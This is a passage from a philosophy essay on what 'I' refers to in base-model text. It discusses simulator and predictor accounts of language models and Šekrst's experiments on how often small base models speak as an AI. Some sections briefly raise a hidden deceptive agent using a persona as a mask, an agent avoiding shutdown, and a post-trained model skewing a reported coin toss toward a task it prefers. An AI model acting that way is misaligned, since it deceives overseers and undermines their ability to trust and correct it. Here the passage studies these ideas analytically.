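*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines another way to explain reference without appealing to the model's intentions. If a page of a Shakespeare biography falls into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. The copy's reference is derivative, because it depends on the original's. A language model could pass on reference in much the same way.

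Unlike photocopiers, models also write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald therefore imagine a program that replaces the names in human sentences with other names at random. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The name comes from one text and the rest of the sentence from another, and the program's way of combining them reliably produces intelligible sentences. They think language models do something similar on a much larger scale. A program that drew single words at random might print the same string by luck, but in their view it would not have produced a sentence.

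Hattangadi and Schoubye object that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility at all. Suppose the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, a language with the grammar of English but completely different meanings. The model would have learned the same weights and produced the same strings. This objection seems weak, because a photocopier would make the same marks whether a text was in English or English*, and both authors agree that photocopies are meaningful. It is natural to say that copies of an English* text have English* meanings, and a defender of derivative meaning can say the same of the model's output.

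New names are a harder problem for the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, a post-trained model, to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and relate some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name clearly refers to Robespierre, although presumably nothing in the training data connects the two. The easiest explanation, they argue, is that the model intended the name to stand for him. This explanation would allow the output to have meaning, because it rejects the second premise of the no-meaning argument.

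Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, keeps the assumption that models have no intentions. He starts from Saul Kripke's theory that a name refers to whoever first received it, through a chain of speakers who each intended to use it as they had heard it used. Requiring this intention excludes people who start a new use, such as calling a pet aardvark "Napoleon". A model can't depart from existing uses in this way because its makers built it to continue the uses in its training text. Koch argues that this design serves the same function as a speaker's intention. His description of the design includes the later tuning of assistants, but a base model has already learned to continue those uses before that tuning.

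Mitchell Green offered an account he considered simpler, based on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which means uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. He argued that models' words also keep their standard meanings, since models are good at grammar. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replied that a phatic act also needs an intention. Austin wrote of uttering words *as* belonging to a language, and someone whose cough sounds like "go" hasn't performed a phatic act. Koch concludes that if models lack intentions, Green's account cannot give their words a meaning.

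### Inheriting a name and inheriting "I"

Koch makes his claim about proper names and what he calls paradigm terms. It suits a name like "Peano", whose uses in textbooks and lectures lead back to one Italian mathematician (apart from any other people called Peano). The uses of "I" in the same texts lead back to everyone who wrote it, and Dana's "I" clearly doesn't refer to all of them, or to whoever used the word most. Noonan makes a related point about people. He says he never fixed what his own "I" would refer to, so its referent can't depend on a chain of uses going back to an occasion when he did.

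Lederman and Mahowald's name-swapping program could change "DANA: I left at midnight" to "MIKE: I left at midnight". The words after the colon would be the same, with the same causal history, but readers would now take "I" to refer to Mike.

The rule a model can inherit for "I" is that the word refers to the agent of the context. Even if Green's account survives Koch's objection, it yields the same rule, because it holds that words refer as their linguistic meaning dictates. All these replies to the no-meaning argument need a further premise to get from the rule to a referent, such as that the agent of each turn is the speaker to whom the text assigns it. They do not establish that premise.

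The training text could supply it, since it contains many interviews in which the person named before the colon is the one who says "I". If a model's design lets it continue a practice of using a name, it might also let it continue the practice of labelling speakers. This is a natural extension of Koch's argument beyond the words he discusses. But the training text also contains plays, and a model can learn the pattern common to plays and interviews without settling which of the two a new transcript is.

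Another source is the prompter, who can decide that "DANA:" marks an invented caller or that "BARACK OBAMA:" marks the former president. Stone and Stojnić point out that "you" in a bank's form letter refers to the customer who receives it, although the people who designed the letter never met her. The prompter's decision could likewise cover every turn that follows a label. But Lederman and Mahowald doubt that a prompter's intentions are necessary. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the request that led to the name. Anyone who agrees will probably say something similar about a randomly produced "BARACK OBAMA:", and then the prompter cannot be the only source of the premise.

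The remaining possible source of reference is the reader, whose attitudes Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising human source for someone who holds the library view. They worry, though, that a reader can equally well understand a sentence traced in the sand by the wind. An additional problem with "I" is that if a dash replaces the label, one reader may attribute the turn to Dana and another to Mike, and if readers supply the agent, neither can be wrong. This does little harm in make-believe, where two people can play slightly different games with one text, but it is less acceptable when the turn might be about a real person. Baggio and Murphy raise a similar concern about a generated biography of Peano. If "Peano" refers to no one, the biography's errors are false only on some reader's interpretation.

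The training text is the best of the three sources for a general rule, and the prompter can add whether a label names a real person, but neither can make Dana real. In her case, the further premise tells the reader whose turn it is, but the "I" still refers to no one outside the story because she doesn't exist, just as a character in a novel doesn't.

### A turn under a real name

Suppose the prefix is the start of an interview with Barack Obama, and the loop adds "I took the money" after the label BARACK OBAMA. No one wrote the sentence and Obama never said it, but it would be strange to tell him that it has nothing to do with him.

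Stone and Stojnić discuss a real case of this kind. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT, a post-trained assistant, to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised lines it attributed to her, including one about Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown", and she replied that she had not written them. Stone and Stojnić argue that her criticism makes sense only if the output means something, because meaningless output could not make a false claim about her essays.

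Mallory can agree that the imaginary Obama interview is about the real man, even though he thinks generated text is literally meaningless. In Walton's theory, a fiction can be about real things. *A Tale of Two Cities* is about the actual Paris, and a reader of the interview should imagine that the actual Obama is confessing. Hattangadi and Schoubye can use ersatz meaning to explain the damage, because people who pretend or believe that a competent speaker produced the words may form false beliefs about Obama.

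The interview could give readers two false beliefs about Obama. The label alone could make them believe that he said these words, whatever the words mean. They would believe that he took money only if they took "I" to refer to Obama.

A defender of "nothing" can still reply that the interview represents Obama as having said a sentence, and that his "I" would have referred to him if he had said it. Readers could then draw the damaging conclusion even if the printed "I" refers to no one, just as a staged photograph can make a man look guilty without any words. This reply is consistent, but the defender must then accept that the turn is about Obama and that it leads people to believe something false about him.

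## What the simulator and predictor accounts say about each "I"

If Dana doesn't exist, her "I" refers to no one outside the story. But a base model writes her turns one token at a time rather than retelling an existing story, and some people think this process brings a Dana of some kind into being. On the simulator account, the model runs simulations of speakers, and Dana is one of those simulations. On the predictor account, the model only estimates what text comes next, including what someone like Dana would probably say.

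### A rule and what it produces

The simulator account takes its terms from janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who in 2022 distinguished between a simulator and its simulacra. The simulator is a rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token, and the sampling loop applies it repeatedly. A simulacrum is anything that appears in the text as the rule is applied, such as Dana, Mike or the flood.

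Janus compared the rule to the laws of physics. Those laws govern how a student moves her pen during an exam, but if she fails, we attribute the failure to her and not to physics. Another student may pass under the same laws. Similarly, Mike may be stubborn, but the network that writes "I stayed" for him isn't, and it may next write something cautious for Dana.

Shanahan and colleagues adopt the distinction and define the simulator more exactly, as the base model together with the sampling program and any user interface. Simulacra come into being only when this system runs. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, though it can produce characters that seem to have both. They also argue that a base model has no "true authentic voice", so the users who sometimes coax a dialogue system into making threats are wrong to think that they have exposed the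 base model's real personality. The model can produce nasty characters because its training text contains plenty of them.

Janus thought it was a mistake to imagine an actor behind the characters that wants only to play its parts well. An agent that wanted to predict text accurately would have reasons to steer conversations towards predictable text, to improve itself and to avoid being shut down. Pretraining doesn't reward any of this, because the network never generates text during pretraining and so its output has no consequences that could raise or lower the loss. Janus therefore chose the word "simulator" for something that role-plays characters without an actor behind them. Since the argument concerns only what training rewards, it makes the actor an unnecessary hypothesis but can't rule out that such an agent sometimes arises.

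On this account, the "I" in Dana's turn refers to Dana, and an AI character's "I" likewise refers to that character. Shanahan and colleagues imagine an AI character that fears for its survival and ask what it would try to save. It might be the servers, the computation that serves all current users, the single instance in this conversation, or a saved state that someone could restart later. Each answer implies a different idea of what the character is, and some become inconsistent with the conversation as it continues. So what an AI character's "I" refers to depends on how the text portrays the character, and facts about the network matter only if they appear in the prefix or the training data.

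### Before the text settles who is speaking

Shanahan and colleagues think a base model is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor with a scripted part, because it doesn't commit to one character in advance. At each point, several characters are consistent with the text so far, some more probable than others, and each new token narrows the set. They call this distribution a superposition, a term from physics.

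They illustrate it with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose someone questioning ChatGPT, a post-trained assistant, gives up and asks what the object was. ChatGPT names something that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, ChatGPT will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, whereas a person who had picked an object at the start would name the same one each time. ChatGPT only produced answers consistent with its earlier ones, although it could have fixed the object at the start by writing it down in text hidden from the player.

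Dana's case looks similar. Suppose she has told the host only that she left home at midnight and reached the hospital at one. She might be a nurse arriving for a shift, or a patient. The loop now writes "DANA:" and then "I". If the nurse and the patient are two possible characters, this "I" could refer to either, and nothing yet determines which.

But they needn't be two people. Readers already have one caller to follow because of the label, and her reason for being at the hospital is just an unstated detail, like the colour of her coat. A novelist who hasn't decided on a character's job can still write "I" for her. On this reading, the set contains different ways for Dana to turn out, and "I" refers to Dana, if it refers to anyone, before the text determines which. This reading doesn't help when a dash replaces the label, because Dana and Mike are different people in the story.

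The comparison with twenty questions also fails at the end of the game. If ChatGPT says that it was thinking of a teapot, this is false, because it had not chosen any object. But Dana's "I'm a nurse" doesn't depend on an earlier choice, because the sentence itself makes her a nurse in the story.

### One prefix, a hundred continuations

A user can return to any point in a continuation and sample again from there. Shanahan and colleagues picture the result as a tree whose branches are different ways the story could go. If someone samples a hundred continuations of the phone-in prefix, Dana might be a nurse in most and a patient in others. In a few, she may never speak again because the host spends the rest of the programme on Mike.

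It's unclear how many Danas this makes. Somebody typed "I left at midnight" once, before any of the runs. If each run creates its own Dana, the "I" in that sentence has a hundred referents. If there is a single Dana, she is both a nurse and a patient. It seems better to speak of a hundred stories with a shared beginning, and to let "I" refer to Dana as she is in the story one is reading, as readers do with novels that have two endings. The prefix alone then can't determine everything about the person its "I" refers to.

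Repeated runs also show how much the prefix and the training data determine the output. Shanahan and colleagues suggest using them to distinguish two kinds of error in dialogue systems. If a system is making something up, its answers will vary widely in meaning, but if it is repeating a false claim from its training text, or playing a character who believes that claim, its answers will stay much the same. Their example is a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup that names France as world champion.

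The same method would probably show a difference between Dana and Obama. If the host asks Dana where she was born, she might name a different town in each run. Most runs would presumably give Hawaii under the label BARACK OBAMA, because so many documents give it as his birthplace. But a stable answer doesn't show that the label names a real person, since the fictional Sherlock Holmes would give his address as Baker Street in nearly every run.

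### Estimating who is speaking

The predictor account describes the same narrowing as estimation. Andreas demonstrated it in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten propositions that its writer believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small language model on them, without any information about who wrote each one.

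The encyclopedia's articles contradict one another, but many are internally consistent. To predict the end of an article well, the model has to treat the beginning as evidence about the author. It seems to have done this, since about 31 percent of the articles it generated fitted an author who believed A and 33 percent fitted one who believed B. The remaining 36 percent fitted only an author who believed both.

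Andreas concludes that this model as a whole has no coherent view of its toy world. He extends the point to language models trained on text by people who disagree with each other. We shouldn't expect such a model to have its own belief about a disputed claim, because the beliefs belong only to the agents it models in a particular text.

For Dana, let s be a hypothesis about what sort of person is speaking. The probability of the next piece of text is then a sum over the hypotheses:

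P(next | prefix) = Σₛ P(s | prefix) × P(next | s, prefix)

This is Kang and colleagues' formula written as a sum, but here the label already names Dana, and the uncertainty is about what she is doing at the hospital. Suppose the prefix makes it 70 percent likely that she is a nurse and 30 percent likely that she is a patient, and that a nurse is ten times as likely to say "I work nights". (The numbers are again invented.)

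| Hypothesis | Probability before the sentence | P("I work nights" given the hypothesis) | Product | Probability after the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana is a nurse | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| Dana is a patient | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.146, so Dana's turn would open with "I work nights" in about 15 of 100 runs. Dividing each product by 0.146 gives the last column.

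Later text can reverse the estimate. Suppose the turn continues with "but they won't let me out of bed", which has a probability of 0.001 if Dana is a nurse on duty and 0.3 if she is a patient. The probability that she is a patient rises from 4 percent to about 93 percent. Readers who pictured a nurse when they read "I work nights" have to change their minds.

The calculation never requires a choice between the nurse and the patient. A program could make one by secretly drawing a hypothesis at the start, with odds of seven to three, and then writing everything Dana says to fit it. Over many complete runs, it would produce each transcript exactly as often as a program that uses the sum at every step. The two would differ only if someone stopped a run halfway and continued it several times, as in twenty questions, because the first program would use the same hypothesis in every continuation.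 A base model in the ordinary loop has nowhere to store a hidden choice, since its only input is the text. Andreas similarly writes that a language model starts without a commitment to any set of beliefs and that each sampled token adds information about the speaker.

Real models don't track speakers as neatly as the formula does. Andreas opens with a sample from a post-trained version of GPT-3 in which the narrator says "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", then adds that their mother always made it for them when they were a child. No one could fit both statements. If "I" had to refer to someone who matches the description in the text, it would refer to nobody. Yet readers still take both sentences to be about one narrator and attribute the contradiction to bad writing.

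### The author behind the speakers

A transcript is usually produced by someone other than its speakers. The phone-in could be a broadcast that a transcriber typed up, or a scene from a novel whose author invented the callers. The implied author is whoever the text appears to come from, and a good predictor has to estimate this too. For example, a caller who mentions that she works nights may just be explaining why she sounds tired if the broadcast is real, but in a novel she has probably seen something that will matter later.

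*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the world as seen through a camera. The camera is the whole process that turns events into training text: people write, some of their writing reaches the internet, and programs collect it, filter it and cut it into tokens. The prefix is an observation made through this camera, from which the model estimates what kind of world produced it. Later events can be evidence about earlier ones. If we know that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably in the ground yesterday.

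They think it implausible that a language model, at least a larger one, simulates only one person at a time, such as the author of the text. What people write depends on their surroundings, so predicting it requires some model of those surroundings. Dana's answer, for example, depends on the host's question and on how high the water rose. A model would probably represent the people who produce the text and their immediate environment in more detail than distant events.

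Hubinger and colleagues also stress that a prompt can only supply observations. In their example, we can tell the model that the camera shows a diamond in the vault, but we can't tell it that the diamond is there. Similarly, the phone-in prefix is evidence for a document with "DANA:" in it, but it doesn't guarantee that a woman called Dana exists. Some documents that begin this way would be records of real calls, while others would be fiction or exercises for language students. In the formula, s can stand for a document and speaker together, so that "a nurse who really called in" and "a nurse in a novel" are separate hypotheses.

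The implied author can also say "I". In the middle of Dana's turn, the model might write "[I couldn't make out the next word]". Readers will attribute this "I" to the transcriber, even though the nearest label is DANA. Similarly, a novelist might add an afterword that begins "I wrote this scene after a flood in my own town." Forum software, by contrast, puts a user name and time above each post but has no turn where an "I" could refer to it.

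However, the implied author of a document isn't the referent of every "I" in it. The "I" in the novelist's afterword refers to the novelist, but the "I" in "I work nights" still refers to Dana. The implied author also doesn't have to be the model generating the text. A base model can write the transcriber's note too, and the transcriber may be as imaginary as Dana. Hubinger and colleagues worry about prompts that lead a model to predict text by another AI without the user noticing. The implied author would then be an AI, but not the one generating the text.

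### Predicting a speaker without being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what people write is a different task from being a person who writes, and a harder one. If someone asks you for random nonsense words, you can make up whatever you like, but a predictor that has seen the first few has to guess which one you will make up next. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that gives the right word a probability of 20 percent. Such a mind could imitate you very well and still be cleverer than you, because it could reproduce your mistakes without being prone to them.

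He compares this to predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, which doesn't mainly involve behaving like a handaxe. By the same reasoning, a network could assign "I work nights" a good probability without containing anything like a nurse.

A commenter on the post objected that its title claims more than the argument supports. The post shows that the training task is prediction, but not how the network does it well. For some kinds of text, something very like simulating the speaker might be an effective method.

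If Yudkowsky is right and there are only predictions, Dana's "I" doesn't refer to them, because a 96 percent probability that Dana is a nurse isn't a person who works nights, and neither is a blend of nurse and patient in those proportions. But estimates can be about somebody. A detective may decide that the burglar who took a necklace was probably left-handed and tall. If there was a burglar, the estimate is about him even if he was short. If the owner mislaid the necklace, the same estimate from the same evidence is about nobody.

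The predictor account gives the same kind of answer for the phone-in. If the prefix comes from the records of a real broadcast, the model's estimates may be about the woman who called, which makes her a candidate for the referent of "I". If somebody invented Dana, the estimates are not about anyone, although the network would compute the same probabilities.

### Whether running the model produces a Dana

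The simulator and predictor accounts agree on which text is likely. The sum over hypotheses fits Shanahan and colleagues' narrowing set of characters and Andreas's inferences about an author equally well. Both accounts keep Dana's beliefs separate from the network, so neither gives a reason to read her "I" as referring to the network. They differ over whether Dana exists once the loop has run.

Someone who thinks there is might appeal to Conway's Game of Life, another of janus's comparisons. In the game, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. One pattern of five cells, the glider, travels diagonally across the grid. The rules don't mention gliders, but anyone watching can count them and predict where they will be. Dana is a pattern too. She keeps her name and history from one turn to the next, and what she says early affects what she is likely to say later.

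If "I" refers to a pattern in the text, almost everything Dana says about herself is false, since a pattern doesn't work nights. If it refers to the nurse whom the pattern portrays, what she says can be true in the story, but running the model hasn't produced a nurse. A defender might reply that statements made inside a simulation should be judged by what happens in the simulation. A trainee pilot in a flight simulator can correctly say "I'm losing altitude" while sitting on the ground. But the pilot is a real person, and Dana doesn't exist outside her simulation. The comparison shows how her statement can be true in the simulation, but it doesn't supply anyone for "I" to refer to.

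Some critics reject the simulator account's main claim because they take simulation to mean stepping a process forward in time. For example, a web page might show a hash, a scrambled string computed from some original text, followed by the text itself. The person who made the page started with the text and then computed the hash. A model that reads from left to right processes the hash first, so going through that person's steps in order wouldn't help it predict what follows. Post-trained models also combine more knowledge than any one person has, which makes it hard to say whom they could be simulating.

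Defenders reply that the model simulates the text. Each step adds a token, which implies nothing about how the network arrives at its probabilities. Shanahan and colleagues likewise decline to say whether a model represents its simulacra internally. In another comment on Yudkowsky's post, a reader tried to reconcile the two accounts by pointing out that people use "GPT" for two things and that "simulator" is the right word for only one of them. It would be natural to distinguish the network, which predicts one token, from the network in its sampling loop, which produces a story.

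Critics can still object that almost any program that works in steps would then count as a simulator, including a chess program that looks several moves ahead. But given the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, a chess program continues with the moves it rates highest, whereas a model trained to predict his games would continue with the moves it predicts he would play.

The defenders' reply seems right about the word "simulator", but it leaves Dana as a pattern in the text, so the account is less useful for finding what "I" refers to. Measurements inside networks might reveal something more that corresponds to her, but the simulator account doesn't imply that they will.

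### A hidden agent behind the characters

Neither account allows for someone who uses Dana as a mouthpiece. Marks and colleagues consider that possibility when discussing their persona selection model, in which a network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure whether the Assistant's personality explains everything an AI assistant does, or whether something else in the network also has goals.

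Marks and colleagues give the example of a short story by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job as vice president and doesn't know that he has been seeking the same job for months. He gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that the network has to model what Linda and David each believe and want, and also what the story's implicit author wants, to write this.

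The story is in the third person, but suppose it included David's letter, in which he writes, "I am sure Linda would do her best." David hopes this will make her application fail, and the author hopes readers will see what he is doing. The "I" still refers to David, even though the author's purposes explain why the sentence is there.

Marks and colleagues describe two opposite views of the network behind the characters. In one, the network is a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own reasons. They compare the network to an actor who could have Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. In the other, the network is like an operating system or a neutral simulation engine. The Assistant is a person inside the simulation, and any goals in the output are the Assistant's.

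They also describe positions between these extremes. A simple mechanism might switch between personas to keep users engaged, even if none of the personas has that aim. One persona might be playing another. Or the network might be simulating a whole story whose plot requires a helpful assistant to become corrupt.

Most of this discussion concerns post-trained assistants. Marks and colleagues note that people usually regard base models as predictors with no goals of their own, and they set aside the extreme view that a base model is already an agent using a predictive model for its own ends. Hubinger and colleagues list "a deceptive agent trying to gain power" among the things a capable language model might be, but they devote their analysis to the predictive model.

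On the operating-system picture, the "I" in Dana's turn can refer only to Dana or, if she is nobody, to nothing. The shoggoth picture would make more difference to whether her words have meaning. Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that generated text has no meaning because no one with suitable intentions produces it, and a creature that chose its words to achieve something might have such intentions. Even so, Dana's "I" would not automatically refer to the creature. When an actor playing Hamlet says "I", he means the audience to think of Hamlet. If he breaks off to complain that he can't live on his wages, the "I" probably refers to him. The creature would refer to itself only if it similarly used Dana's turn to talk about its own situation, and we might not be able to tell from her words alone when it did.

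In an experiment that bears on the dispute, Marks and colleagues wrote prompts in which the human offers Claude one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and says "I'm flipping the coin now". One task was among Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred and the other among its least preferred. The prompt stopped before the result, so the model had to continue the human's turn. In one version, where heads meant the preferred task, the post-trained model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. It showed the same bias across fifty versions. The base model typically gave each side about a 50 percent probability.

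Several of the accounts could explain the bias in the post-trained model. The network itself may have acquired preferences, the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, or the model may have learned to write stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. The base model's result is evidence that it doesn't already share these preferences, but it is little evidence for or against a hidden agent that wants something else and doesn't care which task Claude gets.

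Even a strong bias doesn't change who is speaking. In "I'm flipping the coin now," the "I" refers to the human in the dialogue, whether or not the Assistant's preferences affect how the coin lands.

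## Experiments on whom base models speak as

On either account, a base model can write as a nurse, a patient or an AI, but neither predicts how often each kind of speaker will appear when the prefix doesn't settle who is speaking. A few recent studies have tried to measure this. The most direct evidence comes from Kristina Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?*, which studies what small base models write after a question addressed to "you".

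### Ten questions in five frames

Šekrst tested two models using published checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during training. She ran 34 checkpoints of Pythia-410M, which has 410 million weights, and 32 of a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion weights. Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, dates from before transcripts of AI assistants were common on the web, while OLMo's newer corpus includes some.

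She chose forty test items before the main runs and didn't change them afterwards. The evidence about speakers comes mainly from ten of them, questions such as "Are you conscious?" and "Are you afraid of being shut down?" Each question appeared in five frames.

| Frame | Text before the continuation | Who could say "I" next |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | the question after "Q:", then "A:" | whoever is answering |
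| Fiction | a story in which someone asks a chatbot the question, up to the start of its answer | the chatbot in the story |
| Quotation | a sentence such as "I am conscious", then "was generated by" | no one, unless the text moves on to something else |
| Third person | "Asked", the question in indirect form, then "the model" | no one, unless the text quotes the model |
| Negated | "You are a system with no inner life whatsoever", then the question | the system, or any speaker who takes over |

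She sampled 25 continuations of at most 60 tokens for every question in every frame, or 1,250 per checkpoint. A program then searched them for phrases in which a speaker claims to be an artificial system, such as "I am an AI" or "I'm a language model". A separate search covered third-person mentions like "the chatbot replied".

### Human speakers by default

Pythia produced 42,500 continuations over the 34 checkpoints, and only 62 of them (0.15 percent) contained a first-person claim to be an AI. Šekrst read all 62 and judged every one accidental. The speakers in the continuations were instead people, such as someone discussing meditation or an interviewee answering a reporter. A question followed by an answer looks like part of an interview, and interviewees in the Pile were almost always human.

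The total slightly overstates the result. Twelve of the 34 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, when the network had barely begun to learn English. Their output is mostly noise, so it won't contain claims to be an AI or anything else. Even if all 62 claims came from the later checkpoints, the rate there would be 62 in 27,500, or about 0.23 percent.

A more serious limit is that the search finds only speakers who announce what they are in one of the searched phrases. It would miss a continuation that began "I live on a server in Utah". No search pattern counts human speakers either, so the study gives examples of interviewees but doesn't report how many of the 42,500 continuations had a human "I".

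Šekrst also measured token probabilities directly, without sampling, by feeding the models complete sentences with no prefix to suggest a speaker. Some of the sentences ascribe an inner life to the speaker ("I feel anxious today"), while others describe a machine ("I run on GPUs today"). In the last of OLMo's main checkpoints, the average log probability per token was −4.93 for the inner-life sentences and −6.04 for the mechanical ones, so a typical token in the inner-life sentences was about three times as probable. In Pythia's final checkpoint, the ratio was about 1.7. Part of the difference may come from the odd English of the mechanical sentences, such as "I am open-source", which humans and machines alike would rarely say.

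### OLMo's chatbots

OLMo's base checkpoints produced 765 first-person claims to be an AI in 40,000 continuations, or 1.9 percent. There were none at the start of training or after one billion tokens, but some had appeared by 147 billion. Each later checkpoint produced between 6 and 45, with no further upward trend.

About 74 percent of these claims came from the fiction frame, in which the prefix has already introduced a chatbot. In the bare frame, the rate was only 0.8 percent. OLMo had therefore learned to write as a machine when the text called for one, but it rarely did so when the text left the answerer unspecified.

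Even in the fiction frame, about 93 percent of the continuations contained no such claim (there were about 566 claims in 8,000 continuations). Some of these may still have included a chatbot speaking. If a story has just introduced a chatbot, it can answer "Yes, I get lonely at night" and readers will know who is speaking, but the search would miss this "I". So the 765 claims probably undercount the turns that OLMo wrote for machines.

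Šekrst compares the two ways of writing about an AI by means of a ratio:

ρ = (continuations with a first-person claim to be an AI) / (continuations with a third-person reference to an AI)

A value of 0.01 means one first-person claim for every hundred third-person references. The table gives her figures. She reports the third-person rate of 29 percent, and the other third-person rates are calculated from the other two columns.

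| Model | First-person AI claims | Third-person AI references | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, all checkpoints | 0.15% | about 18% | 0.008 |
| OLMo base, all checkpoints | 1.9% | 29% | 0.065 |
| OLMo base, end of main training run | 1.8% | about 31% | 0.058 |
| OLMo after post-training, chat format | 33.8% | about 17% | 1.95 |
| OLMo after post-training, plain text | 5.2% | about 31% | 0.17 |

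The base version of OLMo mentioned an AI in the third person about seventeen times as often as it wrote "I am an AI" or something similar. After post-training, first-person claims were twice as common as third-person mentions. Šekrst describes this as a shift from narrating what a chatbot answered to giving the answer itself.

The direction of the change is clear, but the base model's low ratio is partly due to the frames. If a prefix ends with "Asked whether it has feelings, the model", English grammar almost forces a third-person continuation. The quotation frame has the base model say what generated a sentence, and "a computer program" is a natural answer. The fiction frame includes a chatbot that the narrator can go on describing. An ordinary interview or forum thread would prompt far fewer third-person mentions of AI, so the ratio could be quite different.

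### Where the first-person AI came from

Šekrst also searched the training text for phrases that models use to identify themselves. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. In Dolma v1.7, a close stand-in for OLMo's pretraining corpus, it occurs 742 times, or 0.28 times per billion tokens. OLMo's developers used selected dialogues as instruction data for the first stage of post-training. This data has only about 0.65 billion tokens but contains the phrase 1,737 times, or about 2,664 times per billion.

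In pretraining text, "I" refers to a human far more often than to a machine. The Pile contains "I am an AI" 95 times and "I don't have time" about 86,600 times. A model predicting who an unlabelled "I" refers to in this corpus would do badly if it often guessed a machine.

Unexpectedly, OLMo largely didn't pick up the assistant's way of talking from the transcripts in its pretraining corpus. One item compares the probabilities of six possible next words after "As an AI language model, I don't have". By the end of the main pretraining run, "access" had 96 percent of the probability among the six and "feelings" had 0.13 percent, so the base model didn't continue with the assistant's usual disclaimer about feelings even though the prefix says that an AI is speaking. After the first stage of post-training, the two words each had about 24 percent.

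Šekrst concludes from the counts that pretraining text mostly describes machines speaking, while post-training data contains a machine's own speech. The claim about pretraining text is hard to establish by counting phrases. Eight phrases of reported speech, such as "asked the chatbot" and "the AI responded", occur 1,415 times in Dolma, but "I am an AI" occurs 1,795 times. Some of those occurrences must be dialogue from novels and film scripts, and others are probably chat logs that people posted online, but a phrase count can't distinguish them. The claim about post-training data is much better supported, because a phrase is nearly ten thousand times as frequent in the instruction data, which can't be due to chance.

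The last row of the ratio table comes from a test of the chat template, the fixed markers that show an assistant model whose turn it is. Šekrst gave the fully post-trained OLMo the same plain-text frames the base model had received. First-person claims to be an AI fell from 33.8 percent with the template to 5.2 percent without it. The base model's rate was 1.8 percent, so post-training roughly tripled the rate in plain text, but most of the increase appeared only when the markers were present. Chat models are rarely trained on unmarked text during post-training, so some of the drop may come from the input being unfamiliar.

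Those markers work much like the label "DANA:" in the phone-in, since both indicate whose words come next. But they don't override everything else in the text. When Šekrst used the chat template to ask the post-trained OLMo for a diary entry "as yourself", 24 of 25 entries described a human life, with walks by a river and jogs through a park.

### Missing the machine and failing to refer

For a model's statement about itself to count as evidence, Šekrst requires, among other things, that the "I" in the statement refer to the system that produced it. She concludes that base models fail this requirement. The experiment doesn't show the stronger claim that a base model's "I" refers to nothing.

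Suppose Pythia continues an interview in which a reporter asks a meditation teacher whether she is conscious during a long retreat. The teacher answers, "I am, but I'm not thinking about anything." This "I" does not refer to the model, but it may refer to the teacher. If she is a real woman named in the prefix, "I" can refer to her, at least on the view that a label can supply the agent of the context. If somebody invented her, "I" refers to her within the story and, as with Dana, perhaps to no one outside it. The count of AI claims would be the same whether she is real or invented.

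Šekrst allows for this. She writes that if the first person refers to something other than the machine, the statement is evidence about that other thing. She needs only the claim that the statement isn't a report on the machine, so it doesn't matter for her purpose whether "I" refers to the teacher or to nobody.

The opposite problem is more awkward for her conclusion. The search measures how speakers describe themselves, but on the standard theory of "I", a speaker's self-description doesn't affect what the word refers to. If the network were the speaker in the relevant sense, "I jog every morning" would be a false statement about the network, and the 0.15 percent would show only that Pythia's statements about itself were almost always wrong. Her conclusion that "I" doesn't refer to the network therefore needs the further premise that the network isn't the speaker. That premise is plausible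 because the text reads as an interview with a human being, but it applies to the AI claims too. In the fiction frame, the chatbot in the story is the one saying "I am a machine", so even a rate of 100 percent there wouldn't show that "I" refers to the network.

So I think the count is better evidence about which characters the models write as than about what "I" refers to. It shows that Pythia's prefixes led to human speakers and that OLMo usually wrote as a chatbot only when the prefix contained one. For the results to favour the machine as the referent, Pythia would have to describe itself correctly, for example as a small network trained on the Pile, under frames that gave it no reason to do so, and no such description appeared.

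Šekrst distinguishes an "I" that doesn't refer to the machine from one whose self-description changes with the framing. In the last of OLMo's main checkpoints, the program classified 53.6 percent of continuations as denials in the fiction frame and 10.4 percent in the quotation frame. A base model's answers should vary with the frame if each frame introduces its own speakers. A chatbot in a story and a person in an interview can give different answers without either being inconsistent, just as Dana can say that she left and Mike that he stayed. If every "I" belonged to a single subject, the difference would suggest that the subject had no settled view of itself. The percentages mean little, because the program counted almost any continuation containing the word "no" as a denial.

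### Answers that contain no "I"

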